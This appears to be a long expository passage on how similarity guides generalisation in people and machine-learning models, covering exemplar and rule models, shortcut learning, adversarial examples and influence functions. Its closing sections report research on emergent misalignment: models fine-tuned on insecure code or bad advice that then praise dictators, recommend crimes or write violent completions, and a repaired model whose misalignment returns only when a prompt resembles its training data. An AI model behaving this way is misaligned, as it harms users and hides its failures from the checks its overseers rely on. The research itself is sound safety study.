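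This account predicts that people will find it easier to name a difference between similar things than between dissimilar ones, because a difference is easier to see once the cases line up. Hotels and motels, for example, both give travellers a room, but a hotel is usually in a city and a motel on a highway. A plain count of features doesn't predict this, and might lead one to expect fewer differences between hotels and motels than between magazines and kittens, because hotels and motels have more in common. Gentner and Markman gave people 40 pairs of words, half of them similar, and five minutes to name one difference for as many pairs as they could. On average, people named differences for 11.4 similar pairs and 5.9 dissimilar ones.

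Connected relations also guide what people predict. In an experiment by Catherine Clement and Gentner, people read two analogous stories. The first contained two key facts, each with its own cause, and the second matched only one of those causes. When asked to predict something new about the second story, people chose the fact that followed from the matching cause more than twice as often as the other. This is close to how a user of a model needs to judge similarity, because a shared cause is a reason to expect a shared result.

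Even so, a good match can lead to a false conclusion. The river analogy may fit well, but planets do not need a current to carry them round the sun. Gentner and Markman stress that such inferences are guesses that need to be checked separately. People also tend to recall old cases because of the wrong kind of similarity. When a new story reminded readers of an earlier one, it was usually because the characters and objects were alike, and readers often rated these reminders as a poor basis for inference.

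Alignment is also limited in practice because it can only compare relations that are already in the descriptions. A photograph reaches a computer as pixels, so some other process has to find the relations first, and any it leaves out can't affect the match.

### Shared consequences

The psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths proposed in 2001 that we should start from the question that similarity is supposed to help with. Given that a case x has some consequence, such as being good to eat, how likely is it that a case y has it too? They consider every hypothesis h about which set of cases has the consequence, and add up the probabilities of those that contain both:

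$$p(y \text{ has it} \mid x \text{ has it}) = \sum_{h \text{ contains } x \text{ and } y} p(h \mid x).$$

This is Shepard's calculation if the hypotheses are unbroken stretches of a line and their probability depends only on their length. If each hypothesis is instead the set of all things with a certain feature, the sum becomes the weight of the features that x and y share, divided by the weight of all the features of x. This agrees with a ratio version of the contrast model that Tversky also proposed.

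With equal weights, the value is now 3/4 for generalising from zebras to horses and 3/7 for generalising from horses to zebras. The two differ because only features that the known case has and the new case lacks can count against generalising. This matches the earlier result, in which the zebra was more similar to the horse than the horse was to the zebra, only if "a is similar to b" means that what holds of a probably holds of b. Tenenbaum and Griffiths leave open which direction ordinary judgements of similarity follow, and allow that these judgements may combine both.

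The same examples can lead to opposite judgements about a new case, depending on which hypotheses are considered. Suppose a doctor knows that hormone levels of 60, 30 and 50 are healthy. A level of 47 seems more likely to be healthy than 80, because healthy levels probably form a range. Now suppose a computer has chosen a mathematical concept and gives 60, 30 and 50 as examples. Here 80 is more likely than 47 to fit the concept, because the numbers are probably multiples of ten.

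Tenenbaum and Griffiths also derive a size principle. If the examples are drawn at random from the true set, each member of a set with |h| members has probability 1/|h|, so n examples have probability 1/|h|^n. The numbers from 1 to 100 include 50 even numbers and 10 multiples of ten. A single example of 60 therefore favours "multiples of ten" over "even numbers" by 5 to 1, while the four examples 60, 80, 10 and 30 favour it by 5⁴, or 625, to 1.

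The size principle can make a new case look worse after more examples, even if they lie closer to it. In the hormone problem, we can compare the shortest range that covers the examples with a longer one that has the same centre and reaches 70. After examples of 60, 50 and 30, the evidence for the longer range is (30/50)³, or about 22 per cent, of the evidence for the shorter one. After 60, 62 and 61, it is only (2/18)³, or 0.14 per cent. A method that adds up the influence of each stored example does not reproduce this, because every healthy level near 70 makes 70 look healthier.

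The argument depends on how people collected the examples. If they chose them without regard to the concept, the hypotheses that fit the examples keep their original weights relative to one another, so a tight cluster gives no reason to generalise less. For example, if a hospital trains a model on its own slides for convenience, the slides will be alike because of how the hospital prepares them, and their similarity is not evidence that the concept applies only to slides like these.

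The size principle doesn't solve Goodman's riddle either. The set "multiples of ten, except 20 and 70" has only eight members, so the same four examples favour it over all multiples of ten by about 2.4 to 1. People ignore it because they find it very implausible before they see any examples, and Tenenbaum and Griffiths accept that their theory doesn't explain where that judgement comes from. They suggest that evolution and earlier learning both contribute.

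It is also hard to write down hypotheses for realistic cases. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Generalization*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe that most earlier models of this kind had worked only on confined, abstract problems. For natural images, they take the attributes from networks trained to classify pictures. On each of six sets of images, fewer than a fifth of a network's attributes were enough to classify about as accurately as all of them. Taking attributes from a network avoids listing them by hand, but the possible generalisations then depend on what the network learned to distinguish.

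### Cosine similarity between learned representations

Machine-learning systems often compare two cases by their representations, u and v. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between these lists of numbers:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

To calculate the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers, we treat them as vectors, multiply them number by number, add up the products, and divide the sum by both vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 because they differ only in overall size, which the measure ignores.

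For yes-or-no features, written as ones and zeros, the cosine is closely related to the Bayesian measure. The cosine for the zebra and horse is 3/√(4 × 7), or about 0.57. This is the square root of the product of 3/4 and 3/7, the probabilities of generalising from each animal to the other. Cosine similarity therefore combines the two directions into one number and loses any asymmetry between them.

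The cosine also depends on the scale of each feature, and a network may be able to give the same answers with different scales. Suppose a network computes its answer by multiplying each number in a representation by a weight and adding the results. Two cases with the representations (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first number by ten in every representation and divide its weight by ten, all the answers stay the same, but this cosine becomes 0.98. If we do the same to the second number instead, it becomes −0.98. Training methods differ in how much they restrict these scales, but a network can give correct answers even if its scales make cosine a poor measure of relevant similarity.

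The distance that Pizzochero and Ratti used for lymph-node patches equals √(1 − cos) for each pair, so it converts directly to cosine similarity. At the new hospital, the median distance was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for errors, which correspond to cosines of about 0.99 and 0.96. In this network, a cosine as high as 0.96 was typical of a mistake. A threshold chosen because the number looks high is therefore of little use, and users have to set one by comparing cosines with actual errors on the same network and task.

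## Generalising from stored cases or from rules

A similarity measure compares two cases, but a model usually has to get one answer from many old cases. In exemplar-based generalisation, every remembered case counts towards the answer, and cases more similar to the new one count more. In rule-based generalisation, a condition on one or a few features determines the answer, whatever the other features are. Both methods can fit the same data perfectly and still give different answers for a new case.

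### Six pots and a seventh

Suppose an archaeologist knows which of two workshops made each of six pots, and then digs up a seventh.

| Pot | Clay | Rim | Base | Handle | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | flared | ringed | yes | North |
| 2 | red | flared | ringed | no | North |
| 3 | red | straight | ringed | yes | North |
| 4 | grey | straight | flat | no | South |
| 5 | grey | straight | flat | yes | South |
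| 6 | grey | straight | ringed | no | South |
| 7 | red | straight | flat | no | ? |

The rule "red clay means the northern workshop" fits all six known pots, and no rule about any other single feature does. By this rule, the seventh pot came from the northern workshop.

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky proposed the best-known exemplar model, the generalized context model, in 1986. Similarity in this model falls exponentially with distance, as in Shepard's law, and each feature k has an attention weight w_k:

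$$s(x,y)=\exp\Big(-c\sum_k w_k\,|x_k-y_k|\Big),\qquad \sum_k w_k=1.$$

For features with two values, |x_k − y_k| is 0 if the pots match and 1 if they differ. The constant c sets how steeply similarity falls. The probability that a pot is northern is its total similarity to the northern pots, divided by its total similarity to all the known pots:

$$P(\text{north}\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{north}} s(x,y)}{\sum_{\text{all } y} s(x,y)}.$$

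With four equal weights and c = 4, each mismatch multiplies the similarity by e^(−1), or 0.37. The seventh pot differs from pot 1 in three features and from pots 2 and 3 in two, so its total similarity to the northern pots is 0.05 + 0.135 + 0.135 = 0.32. It differs from pot 4 only in its clay and from pots 5 and 6 in two features, so its total similarity to the southern pots is 0.37 + 0.135 + 0.135 = 0.64. The model therefore gives a probability of 0.32/0.96, or about one in three, that the pot is northern, and about two in three that it is southern. It also gives the correct workshop a probability of at least 0.82 for each of the six known pots, so we can't use those pots to choose between the model and the rule.

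If clay has an attention weight of 0.7 and the other features have 0.1 each, the probability that the seventh pot is northern rises to 0.89. An exemplar model can therefore behave like a rule if nearly all its weight is on one feature, and some psychologists treat the two kinds of generalisation as the ends of a scale. The rule is the better guide if each workshop dug its own clay, but if the southern workshop sometimes bought red clay, the pot's shape may be more informative.

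### Separating which features a system learns from how it uses them

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) turned this disagreement into a test for any system that learns categories. In their example, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The learner trains under one of three conditions and then has to name a green circle, which never appears in training.

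| Condition | Objects called "dax" | Objects called "fep" |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamonds | purple circles |
| Zero shot | green diamonds | purple diamonds |
| Partial exposure | green diamonds | purple diamonds and purple circles |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well. The learner's answer shows which feature it learns more readily, but not whether it generalises by rule or by similarity. People tend to rely on shape, so Dasgupta and colleagues expect them to say "fep".

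In the zero-shot condition, every training object is a diamond. A rule about colour gives "dax" for the green circle, and so does similarity, because the circle shares its colour with the daxes and nothing with the feps. This baseline measures whether the learner has learned to use colour and can apply it to an unfamiliar shape.

Partial exposure adds purple circles. Feps now come in both shapes, which is direct evidence that shape doesn't matter, so a learner looking for a rule still answers "dax". But in an exemplar model, the purple circles make "fep" a more likely answer, because they have the same shape as the test object. In Nosofsky's model with equal weights and c = 2, the probability of "dax" falls from 0.73 under zero shot to 0.59 when half of the feps are circles.

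Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures from the accuracy on the missing combination:

- feature bias is the accuracy under cue conflict minus 0.5, which is negative if the learner prefers the irrelevant feature;
- exemplar bias is the accuracy under zero shot minus the accuracy under partial exposure, which is zero for a learner that follows the rule.

They first checked the second measure on points in a plane. A linear classifier had no exemplar bias, a Gaussian process (which predicts from similarity to the training points) had a lot, and small neural networks fell in between.

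They then trained a recurrent network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. Accuracy on the missing combination was 84 per cent under zero shot, 30 per cent under partial exposure and 20 per cent under cue conflict. The exemplar bias was 0.54, but the network learned the word "film" much more readily than the sentiment, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from feature bias.

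Dasgupta and colleagues trained image networks of many sizes on photographs of celebrities, using six pairs of attributes, such as being male and having high cheekbones. Accuracy was never significantly better with partial exposure than with zero shot. The size of the drop in accuracy from zero shot to partial exposure depended on how easy the two attributes were to learn, but the fitted line still predicted a drop when they were equally easy. They conclude that standard networks are feature-biased and exemplar-based.

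Extra training data can therefore reduce accuracy. Blond men are rare in the collection. When Dasgupta and colleagues trained a network to recognise men without showing it any blond men, it correctly classified 60 per cent of blond men. This rose to 75 per cent when they also removed blond women from the training set. The correlation between hair colour and sex does not fully explain the lower figure, because other training sets with the same correlation as this partial exposure did not produce the drop.

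"Exemplar-based" here means only that many features affect the answer, including ones the network could have ignored without making more training errors. The protocol tests only behaviour, so it can't establish that a network stores its training cases and compares new ones with them.

### Inputs with no features in common

Both supporters and critics of neural networks have assumed that if networks generalise by overlapping features, they should fail on inputs that share none with the training data. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued for this in 1998 with a copying task. A network learns to reproduce five-digit binary numbers, but is trained only on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0. People who learn the task can also copy odd numbers, but a standard network usually fails to. Training changes a connection in proportion to the activity of its input, so the connections from an input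 that is always 0 keep their random starting values.

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, trained two networks to copy the 16 even numbers and tested them on the 16 odd ones, averaging the results over 100 random starts. The standard network copied only 12 per cent of the odd numbers correctly. The convolutional network copied all of them. It uses the same weights at every position, as image networks do to recognise a dog anywhere in a photograph, so what it had learned from the other digits applied automatically to the last one.

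Their second task comes from an experiment in which Marcus and colleagues played syllables to seven-month-old infants. After hearing sequences with one pattern, such as ABA ("ga ti ga"), the infants paid more attention to the other pattern, ABB, even when all the syllables were new. In their version, Mitchell and Bowers gave each of 12 words its own input at each of three time steps, so the test words shared no active inputs with the training words. A standard network labelled 45 per cent of the test sequences correctly, about chance. The convolutional network applied the same small filter to every word, and one such filter responds strongly to any word that is present at steps one and three but absent at step two. This network labelled 100 per cent correctly, though there were only four test sequences.

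This refutes the claim that networks can generalise only when the inputs overlap. A weaker claim, that activity must overlap somewhere in the network, holds up better. The last stage of the second network keeps only the strongest response to each pattern, whichever word caused it, so "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" activate the same output. Mitchell and Bowers also chose the symmetry themselves, building one network to treat all digit positions alike and the other to treat all words as interchangeable. The networks extended the learned pattern correctly because Mitchell and Bowers already knew which differences did not matter.

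In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, on a rule where similarity gives the wrong answer. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value is 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among the cell and its two neighbours. Gray withheld the outcome for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. If the missing pattern is 111, its outcome is 1, but the patterns that differ from it in one cell (110, 101 and 011) all lead to 0, so nearest-neighbour methods predict 0.

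Some small transformers recovered the missing outcome. They had to predict four steps ahead, so a mistake about the hidden pattern caused errors in later predictions that did count towards the training error. In a first round of 80 short training runs, 8 succeeded. With longer training on the patterns that had failed, 47 of 60 did. This indirect evidence was enough to recover the outcome, since Gray confirmed that two successive steps determine it while a single step leaves it open. Similarity was a good guide once the network had learned the right features. After successful training, a nearest-neighbour method applied to the network's internal representations was right 72 to 100 per cent of the time.

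### Rules and analogies in large language models

Large language models can also handle the ABA and ABB patterns, without a symmetry built in for that purpose. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama3-70B, an openly available model, completed 95 per cent of such sequences after two examples made of random tokens (words or pieces of words). Because the tokens were random, the model could not rely on associations between particular words. However, it had learned a representation of each token during training, whereas the test words were new to Mitchell and Bowers's networks.

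*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) examined how transformers trained on a similar task solve it. Some of their attention heads, the parts that move information between positions, encode a token's role in the pattern rather than the token itself. A later operation uses that role to select the output token. This process is close to applying an abstract rule, at least on this task.

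Natural language is less regular, and there the evidence points more towards similarity. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) studied how the language model GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns. English adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary between the two. Hofmann and colleagues fitted Nosofsky's model and a rule-learning model to words from GPT-J's training text, then compared both with GPT-J on 50 invented adjectives with each ending.

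For the regular endings, the exemplar and rule models agreed with GPT-J equally often. Rule-like behaviour is therefore no evidence for a rule when similarity predicts the same answers. For "-ous", the best exemplar model agreed with GPT-J on 70 per cent of the words and the best rule model on 66 per cent. For "-ive", the figures were 69 and 66 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the invented word "pepulative", the rule model chose "-ity", the more common ending for similar adjectives. GPT-J chose "-ness", as did the exemplar model that counted every occurrence of a word, probably because "manipulativeness" appears 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times.

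Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not form all these nouns by rule. That seems right, but with only two endings to choose from, 70 per cent agreement leaves much of its behaviour unexplained. They also found that people, unlike GPT-J, generalise from the number of different words with an ending rather than from how often each word occurs.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that people depart from rules so often that a language model's failure on a rule-based test may be humanlike. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), however, found that people reliably generalised from the formal relation between active and passive sentences, while language models did worse on the passive ones. According to *LECAT* (2026), how language models learn categories and apply them flexibly remains underexplored. The results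 so far suggest that language models can generalise both from stored cases and from rules, so success on a clean abstract task is weak evidence of how a model will treat an irregular one.

### People rely too much on simple rules

In a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) distinguish three ways people generalise: by simple rules, by similarity to remembered cases, and by abstract rules such as ABA that carry over to new kinds of things. People tend to start with a simple rule and to rely more on remembered cases as they meet the same examples again.

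Rules let people generalise well beyond what they have practised. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2012 experiment by Casale and colleagues in which people learned to sort stimuli into two groups and then saw new ones from a range they had not trained on. They could apply what they had learned to the new range when a simple rule they could put into words separated the groups, but not when the boundary was hard to put into words. Other researchers have since found the same failure to transfer in macaques and pigeons.

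People also use rules where they don't fit. In a 2014 study by Ben Vermaercke and colleagues, people and rats learned two tasks equally well, one that needed only a single feature and one that required combining two. On new cases, the rats did about as well on both tasks, but people's accuracy dropped on the second. In a similar task, about a third of the participants kept to a rule that clearly did not fit the categories. People also tend to approximate a curved relationship with a straight line, and are slow to stop using a feature that no longer matters.

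Thalmann and Schulz conclude that people and AI systems use the same mechanisms but abstract and apply patterns differently. Together with the results of Dasgupta and colleagues, this suggests that people often err by ignoring relevant features, and standard networks by responding to irrelevant ones. Someone who predicts how a network will handle a green circle by finding the rule that fits the training objects may therefore be too optimistic.

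### How a network comes to rely on the wrong feature

In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, deliberately choosing photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. The classifier learned to detect snow, and they used it to test whether people would notice. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues called such cases shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

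A small calculation shows how this can happen without any fault in the training method. Suppose a classifier multiplies two features by their weights and adds the results, with a positive total meaning "wolf". The snow feature is 3 in every wolf photograph and −3 in every husky photograph. The animal's shape is harder to detect, and gives only 1 for wolves and −1 for huskies. If the weights start at zero, each training step changes them in proportion to the features, so the weight on snow is always three times the weight on shape. With weights of 3 and 1, a husky in snow scores

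$$3\times 3 + 1\times(-1) = 8,$$

and the classifier calls it a wolf. Further training increases both weights and brings the training error as close to zero as we like, but does not change this answer. Large networks are more complicated, but a feature that is easier to learn has a similar advantage in them.

The wolves and huskies are an example of cue conflict. One possible remedy is to add photographs of wolves on grass. This corresponds to partial exposure, because the training set then includes wolves without snow but still no huskies in snow. Based on the evidence from Dasgupta and colleagues, a network may still make many mistakes on huskies in snow. Adding photographs of huskies in snow addresses the problem directly.

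Sometimes there is no single wrong feature to find. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. They trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracy was similar on ordinary test images but varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The two methods of classifying the pots are both right about all six but disagree about the seventh, which is the same problem on a small scale.

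A practical check is to train several models with different seeds and compare their answers on the new case. If the models disagree, the training data and procedure do not determine the answer. Agreement is less informative, because the models may all have learned the same shortcut. In the calculation above, every run that starts with weights near zero will classify the husky as a wolf.

### Predictive features that people do not perceive

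People can easily recognise snow once someone points it out, but networks also respond to patterns that people cannot see. In a well-known example, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda led a network to label it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

The change can be tiny because it affects the whole image. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results to get a score. If we change every value by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 1.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.004.

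Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), gave evidence against many researchers' view that these errors came from accidental noise in the training images. They call a feature useful if it tends to agree with the label. If the label y is 1 or −1 and f(x) is the feature's value, the average of y·f(x) is then positive. The feature is robust if the average stays positive even after someone makes the most harmful small change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

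In one experiment, researchers altered each training image slightly so that an existing network assigned it to another category, then labelled it with that category. To a person, the photographs looked wrongly labelled. Yet a new network trained only on them classified ordinary, unaltered photographs well above chance. This was possible only if the invisible changes contained patterns that also predict the correct category in ordinary photographs. In another experiment, the researchers removed non-robust features (predictive patterns that slight changes to an image can alter) from the training images. Networks trained on these images were less vulnerable to adversarial examples but also less accurate on natural images.

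Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, notes that several groups who set out to challenge these findings ended up reproducing and extending most of them. He connects non-robust features with Goodman's riddle about grue, because they too are regularities that fit the data but that people would not think of projecting. Quine's appeal to evolution explains why we don't notice them, but not why we should distrust them. (They are not always completely hidden. In a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone, people who saw images that looked meaningless could often guess which labels a network had given them.)

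Buckner asks whether these features are real patterns in the world or artefacts. By an artefact he means a by-product of how a system processes its input, which can still be useful for prediction. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, carries information about where the light is, but its form also depends on the lens. Predictive success therefore rules out noise but doesn't establish that a feature belongs to the thing in the picture. A feature that people can't perceive isn't necessarily an artefact either, since some birds see colour differences in plumage that are invisible to us. Buckner adds that what counts as an artefact depends partly on our purpose.

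The distinction matters for a new case because an artefact is a reliable guide only while the process that creates it stays the same. Someone who has learned to locate the sun from the flare of one lens can't assume the method will work with another lens.

Buckner suggests three ways to investigate non-robust features. Researchers can classify the features and trace each type to the design choices that produce it, as they did for the checkerboard patterns that some image generators leave in their pictures. They can check whether the same feature appears when they use very different methods on the same data, but the results are hard to interpret without knowing which design choices matter, and similar networks may agree only because they share an artefact. They can also intervene, to test whether a feature can be used to change what it predicts. Buckner used to get migraine auras when cycling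 through a particular forest on sunny days, so an aura was a good sign that he was there, but treating the migraine would not have changed the trees. If biologists could use a pattern that a network finds in proteins to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is not an artefact.

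## Which cases a trained model itself treats as alike

If a network relies on features that people don't notice, we can't tell which cases it will treat alike just by looking at the cases. We can measure how alike it treats them, though, because training a model on one case also changes its answers on others. The more that training on one case changes the model's answer on a second, the more alike the two cases are for that model.

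### How a lesson about one case reaches another

A network's output on an input x depends on its weights, which we can write as one long list θ. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is on a training case. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast that quantity changes as each weight increases. To learn from case A, the training method moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss on A:

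$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_A = \theta - \eta\,L'_A\,\nabla f(A).$$

Here η is the step size, f(A) is the output on A, and L′_A is the rate at which the loss changes with that output. If the step is small, the output on another case B changes by the gradient of f(B) multiplied by the change in the weights:

$$f_{\text{new}}(B) - f(B) \;\approx\; \nabla f(B)\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta) \;=\; -\eta\,L'_A\;\nabla f(A)\cdot\nabla f(B).$$

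Everything before the last product depends only on A, so the effect on B is proportional to the inner product K(A, B) = ∇f(A)·∇f(B), which researchers call the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights affect both outputs in the same way, and zero when the two gradients are at right angles.

For the classifier of wolves and huskies, a wolf in snow is much more like a husky in snow than like a wolf on grass. The classifier's output is a weighted sum, so the gradient is the pair of features, snow first and then shape. The wolf in snow is (3, 1), the husky in snow is (3, −1) and the wolf on grass is (−3, 1). If a training step on the wolf in snow raises its "wolf" score by 10, the same step raises the score of the husky in snow by 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8 and lowers the score of the wolf on grass by 8.

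The gradients in this classifier never change, but those in a deep network depend on the current weights. Two cases that were unrelated early in training can therefore become closely related later.

### Which training documents drive an answer

The kernel describes a single step, but people often want to know which training documents a finished model's answer depends on. The direct method is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the answers, which would take one full training run per document. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training case z on a query z′ as

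$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The two outer terms are the gradients of the loss on the query and on the training case. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights move in each direction. Its inverse emphasises directions in which the loss curves little, because the other training cases constrain the weights less there and a single case can move them further. A positive score means that removing z should increase the loss on the query. Replacing H with the identity matrix leaves only the inner product of the two gradients.

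The derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Developers usually stop training large networks before that point, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The standard fixes make the formula computable, but the result is no longer quite an estimate of the effect of removing a document. A model with 100 million weights also has a Hessian with 10^16 entries, so researchers have to use rough approximations of it. Even the exact effect of removing one document would be of limited use, because it varies between training runs, and if ten documents contain the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing.

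Early results suggested that the links between training documents and a model's answers depend mostly on shared wording. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models in 2023 and found that surface features affected the influence scores more than meaning did. In 2025 Tyler Chang and colleagues found that an influence method was worse than BM25, a standard keyword search, at retrieving the passages that support a fact.

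Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test on small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without the sentences containing the pattern. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since these depended on the missing sentences. They then ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of a test sentence than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern.

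The influence methods did best on quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars" against "There are all cars"), scoring up to 86 per cent. They scored at most 51 per cent on the word order of questions and on words such as "anymore" that need a negation. Their best score on reflexives ("The boy hurt himself" against "herself") was 30 per cent, while keyword search scored 100 per cent. On facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the influence methods scored at most 35 per cent.

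Many of the other influential sentences were less directly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Top sentences with the right grammatical pattern usually contained the same word too. For words that need a negation, about 30 per cent of these sentences used a different word of that kind, but under 3 per cent did for reflexives and questions.

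The links in these models were mostly verbal, with some grammatical generalisation. But the models were small, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and dataset. They note that earlier studies found more abstract links in larger models.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Training a model on computer code can also change how it answers questions unrelated to code, so not all links are verbal. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small dataset, using 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes that users had not asked for. When asked questions that had nothing to do with code, the model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. The researchers called this effect emergent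 misalignment.

A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment with human values and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of misaligned answers as 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate of how often the model gave misaligned answers.

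Control models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect. In a second control, the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. The code in that control was nearly the same as in the original training data, so the code alone can't explain the broad change.

Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing this result, and the answers showed that it was highly unexpected, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up project. Owain Evans, who led the research, described it as a little survey in a mid-2026 interview recorded by Qureshi for 80,000 Hours. He added that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

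Other narrow datasets have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, using 168 prompts from outside those subjects. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time. Harmless data can also change a model in unexpected ways. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on outdated bird taxonomy shifted the identity that a model adopted. It also cites the objection to this line of research that developers rarely train on narrow data alone and that experiments should mix in ordinary data.

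The original effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models separately on insecure and secure code, using two random seeds for each. They tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as deception, power-seeking and violence, with neutral wording that did not invite a harmful ending. Given one that began with a friend's betrayal, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about the friendship ending when it had been trained on secure code, and about a threat at gunpoint when it had been trained on insecure code.

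Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly worse after training on insecure code with both seeds. Three more were worse with one seed. The effect was larger in larger models (correlation of 0.67), and both consistently affected models have more than 200 billion weights.

The effect also tended to appear late in training. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps, before any significant difference in alignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping early avoids the problem. Their advice is useful, but a difference too small to be significant in 720 completions may still matter to someone with millions of users.

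Standard tests can also miss the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, using 10,000 helpful and harmless answers as further training data. Afterwards, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when the researchers added a coding instruction to the prompt, misaligned answers returned on two of the eight questions. This is a real but limited case of what Ebtekar and colleagues call "saferous" behaviour, because the model was safe under the conditions of the repair and less safe when the prompt looked like the earlier training data.

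### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the data serve, during training, as evidence about the kind of author who would produce them. People who hide security holes in other people's code are probably untrustworthy in other ways, and a model of human text may already connect these traits. This would explain why mentioning a security course makes such a difference. A rival explanation is that some of the weight changes that help the model write insecure code also happen to affect its other behaviour.

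Nadaf looked for the first kind of structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran identical responses through the model, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity lay mostly along a few directions, which were largely the same in four unrelated subjects. When he blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers was 0 per cent instead of 27.7. Blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions he had found to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

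This is good evidence that the directions matter in this model. However, blocking them also prevented the narrow behaviour the data were meant to teach, so the intervention may have stopped the model from learning that behaviour rather than from generalising it. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the result of the security-course control in the model's answers. His models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

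Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, consider whether misalignment after fine-tuning comes partly from the model forgetting its earlier safety training. They fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some, which is hard to explain by the bad character of the people who wrote them. If forgetting fully explained the misalignment, a fine-tuned model should behave much like the model before safety training. The two tended to do badly on the same questions, but the correlation was only about 0.3.

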